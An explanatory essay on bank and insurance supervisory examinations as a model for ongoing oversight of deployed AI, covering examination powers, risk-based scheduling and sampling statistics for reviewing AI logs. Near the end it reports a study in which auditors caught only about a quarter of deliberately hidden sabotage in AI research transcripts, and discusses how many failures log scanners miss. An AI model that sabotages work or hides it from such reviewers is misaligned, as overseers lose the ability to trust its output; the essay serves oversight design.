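# Examination-based supervision as a model for ongoing oversight of deployed AI

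## What a supervisory examination is, and how it differs from an audit or a pre-release test

A supervisory examination is a review of a firm by a public authority with the legal right to see the firm's records, question its staff and require corrections. The authority's examiners, who are officials or contractors, review banks and insurers repeatedly for as long as they stay in business. In the United States, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, carries out a full on-site review of each national bank, generally every 12 to 18 months. According to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*, its examiners mainly assess the competence of the bank's management, the quality of its assets (mostly loans) and its compliance with federal banking regulations. Specialist reviews cover other areas, such as whether the bank's automated systems produce valid and reliable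 records.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no long-established counterpart to this routine. The best-known form of outside scrutiny is a test of a model before its release, but the model may stay in use long afterwards, in settings its testers never saw. Deployed AI is an AI system in use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. The developer trains the model and the deployer puts it to use. A bank that buys a language model to answer customers' questions is a deployer, while an AI company that runs its own model on its own engineering work is both. Financial supervisors already examine some deployers, namely banks and insurers, but most developers are outside their reach.

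### Regulation and supervision

Regulation means writing rules that apply to every firm of a given kind, while supervision means watching particular firms and judging what each should change. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue that supervision differs from regulation as much as regulation differs from legislation, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. They also reject the definition that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used, in which regulation is the rules and supervision is making sure that banks obey them. They point out that if supervisors only checked obedience, there would be little reason for the continuing argument about how much discretion supervisors should have.

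In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo explains why rules are not enough by starting with what a regulator can measure. An environmental agency can limit the particles a factory's chimney emits and then measure them, but a bank regulator cannot limit banks to a 1% risk of failure, because nobody can observe that risk. It has to regulate stand-ins, mainly capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The amount of capital required depends on how risky the rules assume each type of asset to be, so a bank can meet the requirement while holding assets that are riskier than the rules assume.

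Tarullo's example is the credit line, a bank's promise to lend up to a certain amount on request. The original international capital rules gave lines of up to one year a risk weight of zero, so they required no capital, and gave longer lines a weight of 50%. Soon a high percentage of credit lines ran for just under a year. Each line complied with the rules, but together they carried more risk than regulators had assumed from the earlier mix of short and long lines. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo reports hearing that some banks now offer lines that are formally "uncommitted" but come with an informal assurance that the bank will honor them. Banks do not formally report such lines to regulators, so somebody has to be inside the bank to notice them.

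Checking compliance sometimes requires a visit too, as it does for workplace safety inspectors. In Tarullo's view, supervision is distinctive because supervisors look for practices that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking any.

That search requires discretion, which has drawbacks. Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so supervisors can be faulted after almost any failure. When Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in 2023, politicians, commentators, bank lobbyists and the agencies themselves put much of the blame on supervision, although the three banks appear to have complied with most of the applicable rules for most of the preceding period. Tarullo doubts that supervision in its present form can do its job reliably. Conti-Brown and Vanatta quote a different objection from Randal Quarles, made when he was the Federal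 Reserve's vice chair for supervision, that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy", since most dealings between supervisors and banks take place outside the ordinary legal procedures. Neither objection removes the credit-line problem, which another rule would only move elsewhere.

### The two powers and where they come from

Supervision depends on combining two powers, which Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* calls information gathering and discretionary authority. The first lets supervisors see non-public information without opening an investigation or suspecting a violation. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data. The second lets them decide how to respond to what they learn. They can give informal advice, demand changes in practice,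 delay a product or take formal enforcement action. Each power is much less useful without the other. Officials would never hear of the "uncommitted" credit lines without access, and if they had access but no discretion, they could report the credit lines but do nothing about them until someone wrote a new rule.

The power to examine national banks comes from 12 U.S.C. § 481, which descends from the National Bank Act of 1864. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, appoints examiners, who examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. (Until 1980 the law set the number at two a year; 12 U.S.C. § 1820(d) now sets minimum frequencies.) Examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. They may also examine the bank's affiliates, meaning companies tied to it by ownership or control.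 If an affiliate refuses to let them in, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and can lose its franchise.

The same section also lets the Comptroller publish a bank's examination report, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank has not complied with the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. Publication works as a threat only because these reports are normally secret. Tarullo observes that outsiders usually see bank supervision only after a bank has failed. He also notes that most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding. Banks usually comply anyway, knowing that the agencies can impose binding measures.

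In the United States, state officials oversee insurers. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), writes model laws, which take effect only when a state adopts them. The NAIC puts pressure on states through accreditation, which certifies that a state's insurance department meets common standards. Under the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026), state law must contain the association's Model Law on Examinations or something substantially similar. The department should have authority to examine a company whenever it considers it necessary, with complete access to books and records and the right to question officers, employees and agents under oath. All fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands held accreditation in January 2026. The program dates from the late 1980s, when Congress was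 investigating why several large insurers had become insolvent. It also saves money, because a state may accept an accredited department's report on an insurer instead of sending its own examiners.

State statutes apply this with small variations. The Illinois law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Authority, scope, and scheduling of examinations*, lets the Director of Insurance examine a company as often as "in his sole discretion" seems appropriate, and requires an examination of every licensed insurer at least once every five years. The NAIC's *Financial Examinations Standards for Insurers* (2024), a state-by-state chart, indicates that the examined company commonly bears the cost. Insurance reports are less secret than bank reports. The District of Columbia makes them public ten days after adoption and Illinois may do so after 35 days, though both keep the examiners' working papers confidential.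 These statutes mainly concern financial examinations, which assess whether an insurer is solvent and well run, rather than market conduct examinations, which assess whether it treats policyholders and claimants lawfully.

The authority that examines a US bank depends on the bank's charter, the document that permits it to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks alongside their home states. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities handle most of the day-to-day supervision of the smaller ones.

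### Audits, licences and pre-deployment evaluations

Three other activities resemble an examination closely enough to cause confusion.

A financial audit is an independent accountant's check on a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of US public companies. Under its *AS 1000* (2024), the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level, that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, and then gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. The auditor's obligation is to investors. Some audits add an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (a control is any procedure or system that a firm uses to prevent, detect or correct a failure). A bank that makes reckless loans but accounts for them honestly can therefore receive a clean audit opinion and a damning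 examination report in the same year.

Auditors and examiners also have different options when a firm does not cooperate. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign, whereas an examiner can put the bank's officers under oath. Banks fund the OCC's examiners through assessments, much as firms pay their auditors, but the Comptroller appoints the examiners, and a bank that dislikes them cannot hire others.

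Examiners use audits but don't rely on them entirely. The FDIC advises examiners to consider reading the outside auditor's working papers when a bank suddenly changes auditors, when its results shift unexpectedly, or when they doubt the auditor's independence. A policy statement in the Federal Reserve's collection of rules describes how examiners may assess a bank's whole external auditing program. State insurance departments must require annual audits to keep their NAIC accreditation.

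A licence, or for a bank a charter, is permission to operate. The authority decides before the firm opens, so it judges plans, people and money more than a record of conduct. Licensing can also involve examination. The Minnesota statute allows the insurance commissioner to examine licence applicants as well as licensed companies.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards before release. Developers, governments and outside specialists all run such evaluations. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024, which the parties have since renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*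 (2026). Developers may provide versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. The agreements also provide for some assessment after release.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 extended the idea by calling for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models", a category of highly capable systems, up to 30 days before wider release, as Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. The order contains no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The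 administration finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not check what developers are expected to do or what happens after a bad result.

| | Who does it | For whom | Access | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory examination | Examiners of a public authority | The authority, on the public's behalf | All books and records; staff, under oath if necessary | Repeatedly, while the firm operates | Demands for correction, with legal penalties in reserve |
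| Financial audit | Independent accountants | Investors and other users of the accounts | Evidence needed for an opinion; no power to compel it | Usually every year | An opinion, or a refusal to give one |
| Licence or charter decision | A public authority | The public, especially future customers | The application; in some states an examination too | Before the firm opens | Permission or refusal |
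| Pre-deployment evaluation | The developer, a government body or outside testers | The developer, and the government where it takes part | The model, sometimes with safeguards removed | Before release | Evidence for the release decision; no licence under the US order of June 2026 |

An examination differs from an evaluation in what it covers as well as when it happens. An evaluation tests a model, whereas an examination covers a firm's managers, its records, and whether its controls work on an ordinary day. A model can do well in every test while the company that runs it ignores complaints, and an outsider would find that out only with access to the company.

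### A gate and a routine

Financial regulators require firms to obtain a charter or licence, then continue to examine them. History suggests that control over entry alone was a poor way to govern firms already admitted. Tarullo recounts that in its early decades the OCC could respond to a national bank's violations only by closing the bank. Closure was so severe a response to a modest breach, and so harmful to the supply of credit, that the OCC often held back. Examiners could still demand that an imprudent bank change its practices, but if the bank refused and had broken no statutory requirement, they had no legal recourse. Congress slowly gave regulators more options, authorizing orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978.

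The two instruments have since become linked. A bank needs new approval to merge or open branches, and Tarullo suggests that a bank may work harder to fix the problems examiners have raised when it is about to apply for a merger. A 1999 law went further, letting a commercial bank join a group with an investment bank only if the commercial bank was "well managed". The law defined this as a rating of 1 or 2 from examiners on the scale now known as CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

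In the United States, pre-release testing of AI models is formally voluntary. CAISI's agreements also allow assessment after release, but that would amount to examination in the banking sense only if the assessors could also see a company's records, question its staff and require changes. How much weight to give pre-release testing and examination is an open question. So is whether a developer's poor examination record should count against the release of its next model, as a poor rating counts against a bank that wants to expand.

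## How examiners choose what to examine and how often

No supervisor has enough staff to examine everything a firm does, so it has to decide in advance when to visit and what to spend time on. Statutes usually set the maximum time between visits and leave most other decisions to the examiners' judgment.

### The calendar

US law requires a full on-site examination of every bank at least once every 12 months, but small, sound banks can wait 18 months. Until September 2026, only banks with less than $3 billion in assets could qualify for the longer cycle. Congress has since raised the limit to $6 billion, and the three federal banking agencies issued a rule on September 10 to apply it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The OCC also requires qualifying banks to have strong capital and a rating of 1 or 2, both overall and for management.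 A bank under a formal enforcement order, or one that changed hands in the past 12 months, stays on the annual cycle.

These visits mainly check whether the bank is safe. The FDIC reviews compliance with consumer protection law much less often, generally every 66 to 78 months for banks with up to $350 million in assets, every 54 to 66 months for banks with up to $3 billion, and every 24 to 36 months for larger ones. Under its revised schedule, the FDIC (2025) returns to poorly rated banks within 24 months. A small, well-rated bank can therefore go six and a half years between reviews of how it treats customers, while examiners check its finances at least four times in that period.

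Insurance departments examine insurers less often than bank examiners examine banks. In the NAIC's state-by-state chart, the usual minimum for a financial examination is once every five years. The minimum is once every three years for high-risk insurers in Florida and for health maintenance organizations (prepaid health plans) in Illinois. New York's statute (FindLaw) requires an examination every three years for property and casualty insurers but lets the superintendent extend the interval to five. California's statute (FindLaw) requires the commissioner to consider financial ratios, actuaries' opinions and changes in management or ownership when deciding how often to examine an insurer and what to cover.

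Market conduct examinations often have no fixed date. In Oklahoma, the five-year minimum applies only to financial examinations, according to *Nature and frequency of examinations*, an entry in the SLIHCQ Database of state health-care laws. The commissioner can examine market conduct whenever it seems appropriate, and insurers must file a yearly market conduct statement that helps the department decide. The National Council of Insurance Legislators' model law (NCOIL, 2025) presents market conduct action as a way to substantiate suspected violations with a "substantial adverse impact on consumers, policyholders and claimants". It would also exclude insurers' cybersecurity from market conduct examinations, because financial examiners already cover it.

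Examiners save a great deal of work by waiting for complaints or odd data before they examine, but this approach depends on somebody noticing the harm. A policyholder who gets a low settlement offer from a faulty AI model may not know that a model was involved, let alone complain.

### Off-site work

Between visits, supervisors read what firms send in. Under the OCC's *Examinations* (2025), a bulletin on banks with up to $30 billion in assets, examiners analyze each bank's main financial indicators every quarter. They also talk to its managers about changes in operations, risk management and personnel, paying special attention to actual or planned growth. They use what they learn to decide where to focus the next on-site examination.

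The NAIC's *Financial Condition Examiners Handbook* (2024), which most states require or expect their examiners to follow, divides insurance departments' work between financial analysts, who monitor insurers continuously, and examiners, who visit them. The analyst keeps a confidential profile of each insurer and helps set its priority score, which determines its place in the examination queue. The score is based partly on early-warning tools, including the NAIC's IRIS ratios, which compare figures in an insurer's financial statements, such as this year's premiums with last year's, and flag results outside the usual range.

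Departments treat a flag only as a reason to look closer. The NAIC warns that no single scoring system gives a complete ranking, so departments also consider factors like new management, consumer complaints, a concentration of business in risky lines or an unusual note in the accounts. Sometimes a single problem justifies a visit. If a generally healthy insurer is owed a large sum by a troubled reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), the department can send a small team to examine that one issue. The department updates the whole schedule every quarter.

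Financial ratios can miss badly controlled operations, which the NAIC acknowledges may take several years to show up in a company's financial statements. Examiners therefore look at management and controls inside the company as well as its results. Before 2007, the handbook's risk assessment covered only errors in financial reporting. The current version also covers strategy, operations and risks that have yet to materialize, and is meant to redirect examiners' hours rather than add to them.

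The OCC has recently left more of an examination's scope to examiners' judgment. Until the end of 2025, its own policies required certain tasks at every bank, whatever its risks. For example, examiners had to assess the risk of discriminatory lending in every examination cycle and check a selection of transactions for flood insurance once every three cycles. In January 2026 the OCC dropped all these policy requirements for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, but tasks required by statute or regulation remain mandatory. The OCC (2026) has also given examiners discretion over how often to review these banks' lending to their local communities.

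The OCC argues that fixed tasks burden low-risk banks and distract examiners from serious financial risks. Examiners may still carry out any of the old checks where they see a reason. But if they look only where they suspect trouble, they learn little about the places they have ruled out. A routine check can turn up a problem nobody expected, and it shows the supervisor whether its idea of "low risk" is correct.

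### The seven phases at an invented insurer

A state insurance department planning a financial examination should notify the insurer at least six months before the "as-of" date, the date of the accounts under examination, according to the planning checklist in the NAIC's *Financial Examiners Handbook (E) Technical Group* (2025). The department should also enter the examination in a national tracking system at least 90 days before work starts. If the insurer operates in several states, the other states then have 15 days to ask to take part. They need a good reason, such as an unusual number of complaints or accounting for at least 10% of the insurer's premiums, and the NAIC specifically rules out "providing work to keep an examiner busy" as a reason.

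The examination has seven phases. They remain current because the NAIC's working groups judged the handbook's 2025 revisions insignificant for accreditation, and the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee Technical Changes* (2026) lists no further changes that spring.

Suppose an insurer called Lakeshore covers homes in four states and has a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of $200 million. A year ago it bought an AI model that estimates what each new claim will eventually cost. Lakeshore uses those estimates to help set its reserves, the amount it sets aside for claims it has yet to pay.

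In phase 1 the examiners learn how the company works. They first talk to the analyst who follows Lakeshore, in person or on a call, because the NAIC does not accept emails as a substitute. The analyst points out that premiums have grown by 40% in two years and that the AI model now makes the estimates that human adjusters used to make. The examiners interview executives, assess the board and decide how far they can rely on the company's auditors. Then they choose the key activities to examine, which are claims and reserving, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price) and reinsurance. They plan to spend little time on investments, which are nearly all Treasury bonds.

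In Phase 2, examiners assess inherent risk, meaning the risk before considering any controls. They write each risk as a statement of what could go wrong, such as "the model underestimates water-damage claims, so reserves are too low." They assign it to at least one of nine classes, in this case reserving and operational risk, then judge its likelihood and impact. Automation makes likelihood harder to judge. A person may make scattered mistakes, but the NAIC warns that an error in a program can make every transaction wrong in the same way.

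The handbook measures impact largely as a share of surplus. A loss above 5% is "threatening", 3% to 5% is "severe", 1% to 3% is "moderate" and anything smaller is "immaterial". The examiners think the model's error will probably occur at some time, which counts as moderate-high likelihood, and that it could cost $8 million. That is 4% of Lakeshore's surplus, so the impact is severe and the NAIC's grid gives a high inherent risk:

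| Impact | Likelihoods that make the risk high | Likelihoods that make it moderate | Likelihoods that make it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | Moderate-low or above | Low | None |
| Severe | Moderate-high or above | Moderate-low or below | None |
| Moderate | High only | Moderate-high or moderate-low | Low |
| Immaterial | None | Moderate-high or above | Moderate-low or below |

The same grid lets examiners discard small matters. A rare $500,000 error in Lakeshore's office leases would score low, so they could drop it. The chief examiner or a deputy must approve a memorandum setting out the plan before the examiners start testing controls.

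In phase 3 the examiners look at Lakeshore's controls. A senior adjuster must approve any estimate above $100,000, and each month staff are supposed to compare the model's estimates with the final cost of closed claims. The examiners consider whether each control could work as designed, then test whether it works in practice. The adjuster approves the large estimates, but most water-damage claims are below $100,000. Nobody has made the monthly comparison since the employee responsible for it left in the spring.

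In Phase 4, the examiners determine residual risk, the risk that remains after allowing for the controls. This is still high for water-damage claims. Reinsurance also started with high inherent risk, but Lakeshore's controls there are strong, so the examiners need to do much less further testing.

Most of the remaining hours therefore go to the claims model in phase 5, when examiners run detailed tests. An actuary estimates the cost of a sample of open water-damage claims from scratch and concludes that reserves are about $7 million too low.

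In phase 6 the department updates Lakeshore's priority score and supervisory plan, which sets out how the department will monitor the company. The analyst will ask for the comparison of estimates and final costs every quarter, and examiners will return in a year, instead of waiting five, to look at reserving alone.

Phase 7 produces two documents. The examination report describes the shortfall in reserves. A separate management letter covers matters that do not belong in a public report, such as the lapsed monthly comparison. The NAIC recommends that the analyst follow up on the company's reply, because the analyst will be the company's main contact until the next examination.

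The order is flexible. If a risk is clearly large, the chief examiner can allow detailed tests to begin before the team has finished assessing the controls. Examiners may use the insurer's own risk assessment and its auditors' work, though the NAIC asks them to be more skeptical of work by the company's own staff. This saves time, but examiners may then miss the same risks the company missed. To partly address this, they can pick a past problem that surprised the company and ask why its risk managers did not foresee it.

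Lakeshore's examiners looked at the AI model because the company's reserves depended on it, not because they had set out to examine AI. They might have missed the model wrongly rejecting claims. If it rejected 300 valid claims worth $5,000 each, policyholders would lose $1.5 million, but that is only 0.75% of surplus, which counts as "immaterial" in dollar terms, although bad publicity could raise the score. Rejecting valid claims would even improve Lakeshore's finances in the short run. Market conduct examiners are responsible for catching this fault, but they may have no visit planned. Anyone who adapts this method to AI will have to decide whose losses the impact scale should measure.

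### Continuous supervision of the largest banks

The largest banks change too quickly for an annual visit to be enough. US agencies assign each of them a team that monitors only that bank, all year, as Tarullo describes. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), by Eisenbach, Haughwout and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes this work in detail. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

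These teams spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that their banks send on business lines, risks and controls. Bank managers already use many of these reports. Team members also meet regularly with people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask open questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" These questions can bring out doubts that a standard form leaves no room to record.

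The teams also plan deeper reviews of particular subjects each year. Some are horizontal examinations, which cover the same issue at several firms at once. If seven banks expect similar losses from a fall in house prices and an eighth expects almost none, supervisors have reason to question the eighth bank's method, which might have looked reasonable by itself.

Examiners dedicated to one bank can work there or elsewhere. The OCC has tended to station examiners permanently at large banks, while British supervisors generally work from their own offices and visit when necessary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, where much of the important evidence is physical. Most of a bank's evidence is on computers, so supervisors can read it remotely. On-site examiners are still more likely to hear about a problem in conversation, but they may also come to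 see things as the firm does, which is one reason for agencies to rotate them.

The European Central Bank (ECB) uses both kinds of team. A joint supervisory team, with members from the ECB and national authorities, follows each large bank throughout the year. For an on-site inspection, the ECB appoints a separate team under a head of mission, who coordinates with the bank's regular supervisors but reaches conclusions independently. The ECB describes the procedure in its *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018).

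The inspectors first agree on the scope, notify the bank and request documents. After an opening meeting, they interview staff, follow transactions through the bank's systems, review samples of files and analyze data. The head of mission then sends the bank a draft report, discusses it at an exit meeting and invites written comments before completing it. The regular supervisors then take over again, telling the bank what it must correct and monitoring its progress. The inspectors have no relationship with the bank to protect, but they have to learn how a complicated bank works in a short time.

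### Frequency, depth and staff

With a fixed number of examiners, a supervisor can examine firms more often only by doing less each time. For example, an authority with 100 firms and 50 examiners, each available for 200 days of examinations a year, can spend 100 examiner-days on each firm annually. If it loses 30% of its examiners, it has to cut each annual examination to 70 examiner-days or examine firms less often. An 18-month cycle would allow 105 examiner-days per examination, but a problem that began just after one examination could go unnoticed for six months longer.

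US agencies now face such a choice. Tarullo cites press reports from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. He also cites reports from July 2025 that the OCC was losing jobs just as a bill on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) was adding to its work. The longer cycle for banks with less than $6 billion in assets frees some time, but not for the teams that watch the largest banks all year. Those teams can only narrow their reviews or rely more on what the banks tell them.

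Software may partly make up for lost supervisory resources. The NAIC's handbook group had draft guidance on using AI in examinations on its agenda for October 2025, and Tarullo thinks AI may ultimately be the best hope of making supervision more reliable. He expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders drastically cut its resources. But he doubts that having leaders who support supervision would be enough to prevent the next failure, because reviews of the three large bank failures of 2023 found weaknesses that had lasted for several years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties.

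## How examiners sample files, and what a sample of AI records can show

Examiners usually cannot read every commercial loan file at a bank or every rejected claim at an insurer, so they read a sample. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for its examiners, describes two ways to choose one. In judgmental sampling, examiners pick the files they think are most likely to reveal a problem. In statistical sampling, they use random numbers to pick files, so every file has the same chance of selection. Only a random sample lets examiners estimate how common a problem is among the files they have not read.

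### Choosing by judgment or at random

The OCC illustrates judgmental sampling with 100 troubled commercial loans on which a bank is still counting the interest as income. Examiners review all four of the riskiest loans and ten from each of two larger, less risky groups. They find that the bank should have stopped counting the interest on all four of the riskiest loans and on one of the other 20. They can report these five loans and ask managers what went wrong. They can't conclude from five errors in 24 loans that the bank made this mistake on about a fifth of the 100, because they deliberately included all of the riskiest loans.

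Examiners usually find more problems per hour of reading when they choose files by judgment, because they can go straight to fast-growing business, recent changes or the subjects of complaints. A random sample is better for deciding how far to trust the bank's own work, such as its internal loan review, because that depends partly on loans that nobody suspected of having problems.

Before drawing a random sample, examiners define the population, meaning the full set of files they want to draw a conclusion about, and decide what error rate they are testing for and how confident they want to be. They must not change either number after selecting the files. The conclusion covers only that population and period. For example, if examiners leave out claims that the bank's auditors have already tested, their result applies only to the remaining claims. Similarly, if a bank hands over an incomplete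 list of loans, a random sample from it can't support a conclusion about the missing ones.

The two methods work well together. In another OCC example, a bank makes loans through three channels, and examiners draw 31 loans roughly in proportion to each channel's size. They find two errors, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are too few to draw a conclusion about that channel, but the examiners now have a good reason to take a new sample from it alone.

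The California Department of Insurance combined targeted and random selection when it examined State Farm General's handling of claims from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. It chose the insurer and the subject because of complaints from policyholders and survivor groups. According to the department's *Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination of the Claims Practices* (2026), its examiners then randomly selected 70 closed claims, 70 open claims, 70 smoke and ash claims, and 10 of the 87 claims in which the customer had complained only to the company. These groups differ in size, so each closed claim in the sample represents about 76 claims and each smoke and ash claim about 41. Anyone estimating an error rate for all the claims would have to weight the groups accordingly.

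### What examiners look for in a file

Claims examiners compare each file with a list of legal duties. A California insurer must normally accept or deny a claim within 40 days of receiving proof of it, pay within 30 days of accepting it, and answer a claimant's messages within 15 days. Examiners also check whether a settlement offer was unreasonably low and whether the insurer explained any denial in writing.

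The California Department of Insurance alleged 398 violations in State Farm General's 220 files. The most common, with 79 instances, was a missing or late letter telling the claimant that the company needed more time. The department also alleged 20 unreasonably low settlement offers. The company paid claimants an additional $41,914.90 as a result of the review.

One file can contain several violations, so a count of violations is different from an error rate, and examiners have to decide what to count. When the OCC's examiners test one sample of mortgages against three consumer laws, they can count violations of each law separately and reach a conclusion about each. If they want to know how many loans have any appraisal problem, they count each faulty loan once, however many rules it breaks.

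State Farm General admitted the 79 missing or late letters but called them unintentional "file-specific errors" and denied that they amounted to an unfair practice under the insurance code. A few bad files can come from careless employees or from the way a company does business, and examiners need a way to tell which.

### What 7 errors in 100 files can establish

The NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*, the standard guide for market conduct examiners, customarily allows errors in 7% of claim files and 10% of other files. A higher rate suggests that the errors reflect a general business practice. Insurers have complained that examiners don't keep to this benchmark, according to *A New Playbook for Market Conduct*, the law firm Carlton Fields' summary of the NAIC's review of market conduct regulation in 2026.

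Suppose Lakeshore, the invented insurer whose AI model might be rejecting valid claims, rejected 4,000 claims last year. Market conduct examiners draw 100 of them at random and find 7 wrong rejections, an error rate of 7%, which is exactly at the tolerance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this sample, runs from roughly 3% to 14%, so Lakeshore may have wrongly rejected anywhere from about 120 to about 560 claims.

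Luck therefore strongly influences which insurers stay within the tolerance. If an insurer's true error rate is 10%, about one in five samples of 100 files will still contain 7 errors or fewer. If its true rate is 5%, about one in eight will contain more than 7. A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. With 35 errors in 500 files, again 7%, the interval is still roughly 5% to 10%.

Percentages based on very small numbers are almost meaningless. In the NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026), a collection of industry comments, the American Council of Life Insurers gives the example of a 50% exception rate based on two claims, where only one transaction was an exception. The council was discussing the data that insurers report each year, but the same applies to samples of files.

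The OCC instead asks how high the true error rate could be. In one of its examples, examiners find two errors in 29 commercial real estate loans. The sample's error rate is 6.9%, which would pass a 7% tolerance, but the examiners can say with 95% confidence only that the rate among all such loans is no higher than 20.16%. A sample of 100 files would show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 7% only if it contained no more than two errors.

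The NAIC's benchmark allows for ordinary mistakes, so it suits a regulator deciding whether to accuse a company of a bad practice. The OCC's method is better for a supervisor who wants reassurance that failures are rare, which is what people usually want to know about an AI system.

### How many clean files are enough

The simplest form of reassurance is a sample with no failures at all. Suppose a share *p* of all files contain a failure. The chance that one randomly drawn file is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Examiners who want 95% confidence need this chance to be no more than 5%, because then a clean sample would be an unlikely accident if the failure rate were really as high as *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

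n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top line is about −3. When *p* is small, the bottom line is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

The formula gives a sample of 299 files to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, the same number as in the OCC's table. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 files. The required sample doesn't depend on the size of the population, as long as the population is much larger than the sample. An examiner therefore needs 299 clean records to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 for either a bank with 20,000 loans or a chatbot with a billion conversations.

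The same arithmetic has begun to appear in plans for overseeing AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors review a random sample of research contributions inside such a company. Small samples are enough when failures are common. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and if 5% would fail, 90 audits give the same chance.

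So far the reviewer recognizes every failure. Suppose instead that reviewers recognize only a share *s* of the failures they read. Each file then has a chance of about *sp* of producing a visible failure, and the number of apparently clean files needed rises to about 3/(*sp*):

| Failure rate to rule out | Reviewers recognize every failure | Reviewers recognize half | Reviewers recognize a quarter |
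|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 600 | About 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 6,000 | About 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 60,000 | About 120,000 |

People can be very poor at recognizing problems in AI records. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) analyzes 104 audits in which people looked for deliberate sabotage in records of research projects. The auditors' AUROC was 0.588, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of sabotaged work from honest work. On average they identified only about 25% of the major mechanisms of sabotage. Somebody had tried to hide the sabotage, so a rude answer or a wrong refund should be much easier to spot. But an examiner who finds no sabotage in thousands of transcripts has learned rather little without knowing *s*.

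One way to estimate *s* is to plant known failures among the records. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted failures, *s* is about 0.6 and they need about 5/*p* clean records. The estimate of *s* will be too high if the planted failures are more obvious than real ones.

### A million conversations

AI systems produce far more records than loan officers do, so reviewers usually begin with software. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. Its team includes staff from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from CAISI, which tests AI for the US government. A log is any record of an AI system at work, such as users' messages, the model's answers and its use of other software. A scanner is a program that searches logs for a pattern, either with fixed rules or by asking a language model to judge each log.

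Suppose a company's chatbot had 1,000,000 conversations last month and a scanner flagged 2,000 of them as possible failures. Reviewers read all 2,000 and decide that 600, or 30%, are real failures. The failure rate across all conversations is 0.06% only if the scanner missed no failures.

The examiners therefore draw 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations at random and find no failures. By the rule above, the failure rate among unflagged conversations is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the scanner may have missed up to about 1,000 failures. It found 600, so it may have caught every failure or as few as 38% of them. If reviewers recognize only half the failures they read, the scanner may have missed up to about 2,000 and caught only 23%.

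Getting a much better answer takes far more reading. To show that the scanner missed no more than 60 failures, and so caught at least 90%, the examiners would need to read about 50,000 conversations and find no failures. At five minutes each, that would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years' work for one person, compared with 250 hours for the 3,000 conversations.

Random reading is even less useful for finding rare, severe failures. Suppose the chatbot gave real help to someone planning a poisoning in ten of the million conversations, and the scanner missed all ten. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the formula gives a sample of 300,000. The true figure is nearer 260,000, because the formula assumes the sample is a small part of the population, but that is still too many to read by hand.

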